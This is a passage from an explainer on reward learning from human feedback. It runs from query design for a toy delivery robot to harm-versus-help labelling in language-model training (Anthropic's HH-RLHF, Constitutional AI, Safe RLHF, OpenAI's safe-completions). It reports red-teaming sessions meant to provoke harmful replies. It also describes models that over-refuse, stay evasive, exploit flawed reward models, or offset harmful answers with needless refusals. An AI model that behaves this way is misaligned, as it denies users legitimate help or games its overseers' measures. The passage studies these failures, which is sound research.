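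The delivery robot could use such a question to prepare for a change in the building. Suppose the robot knows that the delivery matters but not whether the penalty for breaking a vase is 20 points or 5. The long route is best in either case, so a designer who can choose any reward function will choose one that produces the long route, and the robot learns nothing about the penalty. If someone then closes the long route, the robot won't know whether to take the short one, which is worth −14 points with the larger penalty and 1 with the smaller. It could have found out by asking the designer to compare a reward function that leads to the short route with one that leads to staying put.

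Comparing inferior options can also yield more information in total. If the designer always picks the best of ten reward functions, the robot can receive only ten different answers. Comparing them two at a time can eventually teach the robot the complete ranking, which is one of 10 × 9 × ... × 1 = 3,628,800 possible orders.

A long list of differences between two reward functions may be hard to judge, so the researchers also tried fixing most of the numbers and asking the designer to set one. For example, the robot could fix the penalties at 1 point per step and 20 for the vase, then ask how many points a delivery is worth. Any value above 8 makes the robot take the long route, so an answer of 12 shows that the designer wants the delivery but not that it is worth exactly 12.

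Mindermann and colleagues tested both kinds of question in a flight-shopping task and a navigation task. After as few as five queries, agents behaved better in new environments when the overseer chose from small sets of reward functions, even when the sets were random, than when the overseer repeatedly chose freely among all the functions. Large sets did better at first because they quickly identified the best behaviour, but small sets were needed later to compare the other behaviours. Choosing the sets by information gain improved the results further.

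The designers in these tests were all programs that followed the same formula as the learning method, so the tests don't show how accurately people would answer. The method also cannot learn about a feature that is missing from the training environment. If none of the buildings in which the designer watches the robot contains a vase, the robot behaves the same way whatever the penalty for breaking one, so the designer has no reason to prefer one penalty over another.

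### Asking about behaviour that has not happened

A robot could fill this gap by showing the overseer an imagined trip in which it breaks a vase. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed a method for this called ReQueST. It works as follows:

1. Collect recordings of behaviour and train a model that predicts how the environment responds to each action.
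2. Use the model to construct imagined trajectories that would make informative questions.
3. Ask the overseer to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and train several reward models on the labels.
4. Repeat until the overseer is satisfied, then let the agent act in the real environment.

ReQueST constructs each trajectory by maximising

J + λ × log(probability of the trajectory under the prediction model)

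J is an acquisition function, and λ controls how realistic the trajectory has to be. Each round of questions uses four versions of J:

| What the trajectory maximises | What the question can reveal | What the delivery robot might show after the prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between the reward models | Where the robot is uncertain | Taking the long route |
| Predicted reward | Behaviour that the robot wrongly considers good | Standing still |
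| The negative of predicted reward | Whether the robot recognises danger | Breaking the vase |
| Difference from earlier questions | Behaviour that nobody has judged yet | Visiting an unused corridor |

The trip along the long route would teach the robot that delivery is good. The overseer would probably label standing still "neutral", as the robot already predicts, so the label would add nothing. But the overseer would see that the robot does not plan to deliver the cup and could continue the questions before letting it start work.

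In a navigation task, the agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It started far from the trap in training and close to it in the test. Methods that used only questions about real behaviour never learned about the trap, and the resulting agents failed 75% of the time. With ReQueST, which also uses questions about imagined behaviour, the reward model recognised every unsafe state and the agent never entered one. Reddy and colleagues had designed the task so that questions about imagined behaviour would help, and a program answered the questions. When the test conditions matched the training conditions, ReQueST did no better than methods that used only real behaviour, and sometimes did worse.

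Imagined questions can also become so strange that people cannot judge them. In the navigation task, the method needed unrealistic trajectories that could jump straight to the trap, but in a car-racing game it did best when every trajectory had to follow the prediction model exactly. The most useful questions in that game had the lowest predicted reward, because they showed the car leaving the road, which seldom happened in the recordings.

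*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the programs with paid workers. The agent had to collect three apples in an arena without falling off the edge. Twenty people spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena to train the prediction model, and one person then spent 10 hours judging imagined clips. The agent ate two apples on average, and training it caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning.

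Most of the remaining falls happened while the workers were exploring, so collecting data for the prediction model was the main source of both harm and labour. When the researchers removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the whole process, the agent was about as safe as before. Someone who has seen a vase break may therefore not have to break another to teach the robot, provided the robot's imagined clips are clear enough to show the danger coming.

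### What form the answer takes

The workers gave their judgments as reward sketches, curves drawn with a mouse to show how good each moment of a clip was, from −1 to 1. Rahtz and colleagues told them to draw the curve higher as the agent came closer to an apple and to make it negative near the edge. An agent that maximised this reward would walk up to an apple and stand next to it. The workers had followed their instructions correctly, but the instructions were about distance, and the task was to eat the apples. The researchers fixed this with a formula that added a bonus of 100 points whenever the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, which suggested that an apple had disappeared.

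Richer answers save time only if people can give them reliably. Christiano and colleagues found that in some domains people could compare two clips more easily than score them, and that comparisons were equally useful for learning. Comparisons of short clips took hardly longer than comparisons of single moments, but the agent learned considerably more from them.

Another option is to let people say that they see no difference. Bıyık and colleagues modelled this with a threshold δ, the smallest difference that a person notices:

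P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(δ + reward of B − reward of A))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

With δ = 0, this is the usual comparison formula. For "long route or stay?" under H1, a threshold of 1 gives probabilities of 73% for "long", 5% for "stay" and 22% for "about equal". Without the third option, the overseer would have said "stay" by mistake 12% of the time. "About equal" is also informative, because under H2 the long route is 8 points worse than staying put and the overseer would call them equal less than 0.1% of the time. The robot can therefore take "about equal" as strong evidence for H1 and deliver the cup. The third option raises the expected information gain from 0.72 to 0.86 bits. In simulations, it consistently reduced the number of wrong answers.

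### When to ask

An agent's behaviour changes during training, and so do the clips it can show the overseer. Suppose the delivery robot at first either takes the short route or stands still. If the overseer answers all the questions at this stage, they will always choose standing still. The robot learns to stand still, and further training on the same answers cannot correct this because the overseer never compared standing still with the long route.

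Christiano and colleagues tested this by asking all the questions at the beginning of training instead of throughout. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward, and agents that maximised it behaved oddly. Like the lander that stayed in the air, some Pong agents learned only what to avoid. They could avoid losing points but not score them, which led to extremely long volleys.

The best kind of question may also change during training. In an image-recognition test, Reddy and colleagues found that questions about unfamiliar examples helped at first but later wasted the overseer's time, because they kept returning to similar images. Rahtz and colleagues used clips of random behaviour for their first 500 questions. For the next 200, they used the reward model to construct clips with especially high or low predicted reward, which exposed mistakes that an agent might otherwise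 have exploited.

Asking later allows more damage if the agent acts in the real world in the meantime. A robot that masters the short route before asking about the vase will have broken several vases by then. Asking about imagined behaviour reduces this problem, because the overseer can judge the robot's next plan before the robot carries it out.

### Whom to ask

Different overseers may know about different parts of a task. Suppose the delivery robot can ask either a guard or the person at the table. The guard knows everything about the vase but not whether anyone wants the cup, and the person at the table is wrong one time in ten. H1 and H2 are equally likely, and the robot considers asking "long route or stay?".

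| Overseer | Chance of a correct answer | Information | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard, who has to guess | 50% | 0 bits | 0 points |
| Person at the table | 90% | 0.53 bits | 0.5 points |

If the person at the table says "long", the robot gives H1 a probability of 90% and expects 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = 1 point from the long route. It has a 50% chance of hearing this answer, so the question is worth 0.5 points. The robot should still ask if it loses 0.2 points for interrupting the person.

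*Active Teacher Selection for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) formalises how a learner decides when to ask for feedback and whom to ask, when teachers can differ in rationality, expertise and cost. A general reliability score is not enough for the delivery robot, because the guard is the better person to ask about another fragile object but cannot help with whether to deliver.

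The robot also has to know what each overseer's answer is about. A guard who doesn't know about the cup may say "stay" rather than guess at random, because standing still is certain to be safe. If the robot assumes the guard's answer also reflects what the person at the table wants, it rules out H1 and never delivers the cup.

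## Judgments of harm and of help in training language models

If the delivery robot asks for feedback from a guard who cares only about the vase, it may learn to stand still. Developers of language models had a similar problem when they asked people which of two replies was more harmful. A bare refusal is seldom the more harmful reply, so a model can score well on these judgments without helping anyone. One result is over-refusal, where a model refuses a request it could have answered safely.

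### Two questions for the raters

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, trained an early assistant. Paid workers chatted with a language model that offered two replies at each turn. In helpfulness sessions, the workers asked for help with a task and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In red-teaming sessions, they tried to provoke the model into using toxic language or helping with a harmful aim, such as planning a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply. The conversation then continued from the chosen reply. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

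The replies came from three kinds of model:

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| An early model that behaved as if it had just read examples of good dialogue | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same model, with an automatic filter that picked the best of several attempts | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained by reinforcement learning | 22,000 | 0 |

A preference model, also called a reward model, learned from these choices to score the better reply higher. In red-teaming, the better reply was the one the worker had not chosen.

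A preference model trained only on the red-teaming data did much worse than chance at predicting which reply workers found more helpful. A model trained only on the helpfulness data also did much worse than chance at predicting the harm judgments. The first model tended to prefer the less helpful reply, whereas it would have been right about half of the time if the harm judgments had carried no information about helpfulness. A likely reason is that the more harmful reply in a red-teaming session often does more of what the user asked.

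Preference models trained on both data sets did well on both, and the larger models were less sensitive to the balance between the two sets. When the researchers gave the harm data ten times as much weight, accuracy on the helpfulness data fell by 7.4% in the smallest model but only 1.5% in the largest.

### How harm labels can teach refusal

At an early stage of the project, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated replies to any remotely sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure at all. A tempting explanation runs as follows:

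1. Harm labels only rank replies by how bad they are.
2. A refusal always ranks as safe.
3. Therefore, harm labels alone teach a model to refuse.

The red-teaming labels ranked replies only by how bad they were. For a single pair of replies, asking workers which was more harmful should produce the same label as asking which was less harmful. But workers chose the more harmful reply and the conversation continued from it, so each choice moved the conversation in a worse direction. If an overseer always sent the delivery robot further along the worse of two paths, the robot would gather many comparisons near broken vases and hardly any near the table.

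Bai, Jones and colleagues conclude that, beyond the first turn of a conversation, their models never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request might be like, because the data gave guidance only on what not to do. The researchers had chosen this design to explore the models' weaknesses thoroughly, but they advise others to let workers choose the reply that moves the conversation in a better direction. However, in early versions of the experiment, workers sometimes found it confusing to provoke harm while choosing the least harmful reply, and they made mistakes.

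How a rater ranks a refusal for safety depends on what the rater counts as harm. "I can't answer that" contains no toxic language and doesn't help someone who is planning to rob a bank. But a reply that explains why the request is harmful, and perhaps persuades the person to give up the plan, could do more to prevent harm. The researchers informally call a model that replies this way a "hostage negotiator". A rater who judges replies by how well they prevent harm would rank its reply above a simple refusal.

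The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true, because the harm labels rate a good, safe answer as highly as a refusal. In the same way, the prohibition on breaking the vase leaves a tie between the long route and staying put. The argument also needs the premise that something breaks the tie in favour of refusal.

Perhaps good safe answers were rarely among the options. More than 95% of the red-teaming comparisons used the earliest model, and none used the models trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers also discarded comparisons in which the worker had only the weakest preference. This probably removed many pairs of harmless replies, including some that could have shown the difference between a curt refusal and a thoughtful one.

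Refusing is also easier to learn than helping, because the model only has to recognise harmful requests. A separate experiment in the same paper suggests that this takes little data. The researchers built detectors that measured how far a prompt's representation inside the language model lay from those of ordinary requests. After seeing ten harmful prompts, the best detector ranked a random harmful prompt as more suspicious than a random ordinary one about 94% of the time.

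Finally, training can turn a slight preference into a fixed habit. Suppose people compare the delivery robot's long route with standing still and say which is more harmful. Neither breaks the vase, but a moving robot looks a little riskier, so 60% say the long route is more harmful. By the Bradley–Terry formula, standing still then scores ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.41 points higher. A robot that only maximises this score stands still every time, even though 40% of the raters judged standing still more harmful.

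The assistant was trained on helpfulness data as well as harm labels. Bai, Jones and colleagues found that its harmlessness scores had risen to the top of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still in the usual range. They concluded that training had emphasized harmlessness too much and helpfulness too little. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. Some refusals may also have come from the helpfulness data, because the detailed instructions for those sessions told workers that the assistant should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests.

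### Written principles in place of harm labels

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) describe the earlier project slightly differently. They write that workers simply chose the more harmless reply, which probably rewarded evasiveness, and note in a footnote that asking workers for the more harmful reply may also have contributed to the problem. They add that after a single objectionable request, the earlier assistant could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation.

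Their solution was to replace the human harm labels with a short list of written principles, which they call a constitution. The method has five steps:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt that someone wrote to provoke harm. The answer is usually harmful.
2. The same model criticises its answer according to one of 16 principles, drawn at random, and rewrites it. It does this four times.
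3. The researchers fine-tune a new model on the rewritten answers, together with ordinary helpful answers.
4. The new model writes two replies to each harmful prompt, and another language model chooses the better one according to a randomly drawn principle.
5. A preference model learns from these choices and from human judgments of helpfulness, and reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to score well on it.

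In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The first answer recommends an app. The rewritten answer advises against this because it would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. Under the principle for one of the comparisons, the better reply is the one that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

The rewriting changes the options before anyone compares them. The first model engages with the request, so its rewritten answers usually still discuss the subject rather than evade it. The next model learns to produce similar answers, which then appear in the pairs for comparison. A good safe answer can therefore win, whereas in the earlier project it was often missing. The rewritten answers work like the delivery robot's prior policy when it favoured delivering.

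The harm data consisted of 182,831 comparisons, one for each prompt. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts, and a language model wrote the rest. The helpfulness data consisted of 135,296 human comparisons. The researchers recorded the judging model's choice as a probability, such as 70% for one reply, which worked much better than recording only the winner. When the judging model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were always close to 0% or 100%. The researchers limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%, because otherwise the assistant learned to give more extreme replies.

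In tests with human raters, the resulting assistant was less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than models trained on human harm labels, and it was almost never evasive. But the raters had a new instruction to prefer a reply that explained its objection over an evasive one if the two were equally harmless. The older type of model had learned from judgments made without this rule, so the test does not show whether the improvement came from using principles or from asking a better question.

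The test shows that the way a question defines harmlessness can affect whether a model seems to improve with training. Under the new instructions, the older type of model's harmlessness rating fell late in training, and Bai, Kadavath and colleagues suspect that it had become more evasive. On a separate scale that measured only how harmful its replies were, the same kind of model became less harmful as training continued.

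Even with the principles, the assistant overdid safety when it was trained too much. It reacted harshly to harmful prompts or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies, where it might once have said "I can't answer that". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreacting and accusing the user. From reading samples, they thought the replies improved, but they did not measure this. Using more principles made no clear difference to the harmlessness scores of rewritten answers.

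### Separate scores joined by a multiplier

Another approach is to ask the same person about harm and help separately. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had workers check each reply against 14 categories of harm and mark it safe only if it passed them all. The workers then ranked pairs of replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so they didn't have to decide which mattered more. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a complete and well-organised answer ranks higher for helpfulness, while a refusal that mentions the legal risks ranks higher for harmlessness.

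The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, and the harm judgments train a cost model. The cost model learns from the harm rankings through the Bradley–Terry formula, with costs in place of rewards, and from each reply's safe-or-harmful label through

P(A is harmful) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−cost of A))

Comparisons determine only the difference between two costs. The safe-or-harmful labels also set zero as the border between harmless and harmful replies. A reply with a cost of 2 has an 88% probability of being harmful, and one with a cost of −2 has a 12% probability. If a good answer and a refusal both have costs below zero, the reward model's scores can determine which one training favors.

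The language model then learns to maximise its average reward, on condition that

average cost + d ≤ 0

where a larger d makes the limit stricter. To enforce the limit, the algorithm gives each reply a score of reward − λ × cost. The number λ, a Lagrange multiplier, starts as an ordinary penalty weight but changes during training. It rises when the average cost exceeds the limit and falls when there is room to spare.

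Suppose the delivery robot's reward model gives 6 points to the short route, 2 to the long route and 0 to staying put, while its cost model gives 1 to the short route and −1 to each of the others. The robot chooses the short route when λ is below 2 and the long route when λ is above 2. It never chooses to stay put, because that has the same cost as the long route and a lower reward. Setting d to 1 forbids the short route, and setting d to 0.8 allows the short route on at most one trip in ten.

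The limit can have a strange effect if the cost model rates standing still as especially safe. Let the cost of standing still be −3, with d = 0. The robot then earns most by taking the short route three quarters of the time and standing still for the rest. Its average cost is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−3) = 0, and its average reward is 4.5 points. Dividing its trips equally between the two routes would also meet the limit but earn only 4 points. A language model could similarly offset the cost of harmful answers with needless refusals.

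This can happen because the limit applies to the average. Dai and colleagues wanted every reply to be harmless, but this was hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods. HC-RLHF replaces this limit with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

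Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of training to Alpaca-7B, a small language model that sometimes gave harmful answers. From the second round, they added prompts that researchers had successfully used to provoke harmful replies. Human evaluators found the final model significantly more helpful and less harmful than the original. *BeaverTails* (2023), which presents a data set with separate judgments of harm and help, reports no significant correlation between the helpfulness score and whether a reply was safe. Bai, Jones and colleagues, by contrast, found a strong conflict between data from separate helpfulness and red-teaming sessions. Even without a correlation across a whole data set, helpfulness and safety still conflict for a request such as the one about becoming a serial killer.

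### Grading the reply instead of the request

Some developers trained models to decide whether a request was safe and then either answer it fully or refuse. But harmless and harmful requests can ask for the same information. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) describe two requests to the company's o3 model for the details of a circuit that ignites pyrotechnic material. The model fully answered the one that looked like a technical calculation and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

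Their alternative, called safe-completion training, judges the reply. The model first learns to choose between a direct answer, a partial answer without dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests something else. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores lie between 0 and 1. Safety is 1 if the reply follows OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a serious violation, and in between for a minor one. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a well-explained refusal or a safer way to reach the user's goal. For a request with both harmless and harmful uses, the scores might be:

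| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| General explanation without the dangerous details | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Refusal with a reason and alternatives | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Bare refusal | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A harm score alone would rate the last three replies equally. With the product, a bare refusal scores no higher than the dangerous answer, so training encourages the model to produce a better reply. OpenAI also changed its policy to depend on whether a reply would make harmful action materially easier, instead of whether the user was asking for advice on wrongdoing. The policy still requires a refusal if the user states a clear intention to cause harm.

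Multiplying helpfulness by safety does not rule out every violation. As with a penalty, a gain in helpfulness can outweigh a loss of safety. For example, a full answer to another request that scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety earns 0.8, more than a perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness of 0.7.

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. Reviewers from outside OpenAI judged replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing the company's policy or knowing which model had written each reply.

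| Model | Replies rated safe | Comparisons in which it was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Test model with refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Test model with safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe-completion training) | 90% | 56% |

In the remaining comparisons, the reviewers found the two replies equally helpful. The results for the test models are better evidence about the training method than the comparison between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, because those two models also differed in their data, design and general ability. By these ratings, about 10% of GPT-5 Thinking's replies were unsafe in 2025, compared with 15% of o3's. The prompts came from conversations about illicit behaviour, so the rates in everyday use would be different.

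OpenAI also used a language model to grade replies to about 9,000 safety-related prompts. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe replies more often than o3, by 9 percentage points when the user's intention was unclear and by 10 when it was malicious. In the test models, safe-completion training raised the helpfulness of safe replies to malicious prompts by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of this increase comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 point and useful safety information 2, so a model can gain a point by explaining its refusal without doing any more of what the user asked.

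The new method also reduced the severity of mistakes. In a test with 620 biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The prompts included harmless questions that looked dangerous, to reveal over-refusal. The test model with safe-completion training was about as safe on these prompts as the one with refusal training, and its safe replies were about half a point more helpful. However, it was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained model on malicious requests about illicit behaviour in the larger test. Yuan and colleagues believe the additional failures were mostly minor, which would fit a reward that tolerates small violations.

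Other researchers try to improve a model's refusals without changing which requests it refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that steers refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives while the model is writing its reply.

### Feedback in words

All these methods eventually reduce a judgment to numbers. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* that "redundant but correct" and "compact but full of typos" might both become a score of 0.8, although the replies need different improvements. A prohibition loses information in the same way when it becomes a score. If a reviewer writes "leave out the quantities, because someone could use them as a recipe, but do explain the chemistry", the comment identifies the dangerous part, gives the reason and describes a better answer. A low score could equally mean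 that the model should have refused.

Their method trains a model on replies together with the comments that they received. During training, the comment appears before the user's request, and the model learns to produce the reply that earned it. The ideal result is

P(reply, given the request and the comment) ∝ P(reply, given the request) × P(comment, given the request and the reply)

The first factor on the right is the original model's probability of giving the reply, and the second is the probability that a reviewer would make this comment about it. The trained model can take a favourable comment as input and produce a reply that would deserve it. The researchers then collect new comments on these replies and train the model again on them.

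For example, suppose the delivery robot again starts with a prior policy of 0.6 for the short route, 0.3 for the long route and 0.1 for staying put. The overseer says "nothing broke" 90% of the time when this is true. If the robot infers which behaviour would earn this comment, it rules out the short route and gives the long route a probability of 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.09) = 75%, the same as after learning from interventions. If the comment is "the cup arrived and nothing broke", only the long route fits, and its probability is 100%. This second comment teaches the robot more than a stop signal would because it mentions the delivery as well as breakage.

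The method also does not need every comment to be clearly positive or negative. A model can learn from "correct but too long" about one reply and "short but wrong" about another, then produce a reply that is "correct and short", even if it rarely wrote one before. This relies on the model's existing understanding of language. In pilot experiments, the method matched or beat two strong score-based methods, training the model on its highest-scoring replies and GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

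*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* presents two ways for a model to learn from written criticism during training, since nobody will be there to criticise each reply when people use it. In self-distillation, the model answers, reads a critique and answers again, then learns to give the second answer straight away. In feedback modelling, it also learns to predict the critique. Both methods consistently outperformed strong alternatives on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. In these tasks the critic and the model have the same goal, a better answer, so the results do not show whether written criticism would also reduce needless refusals.
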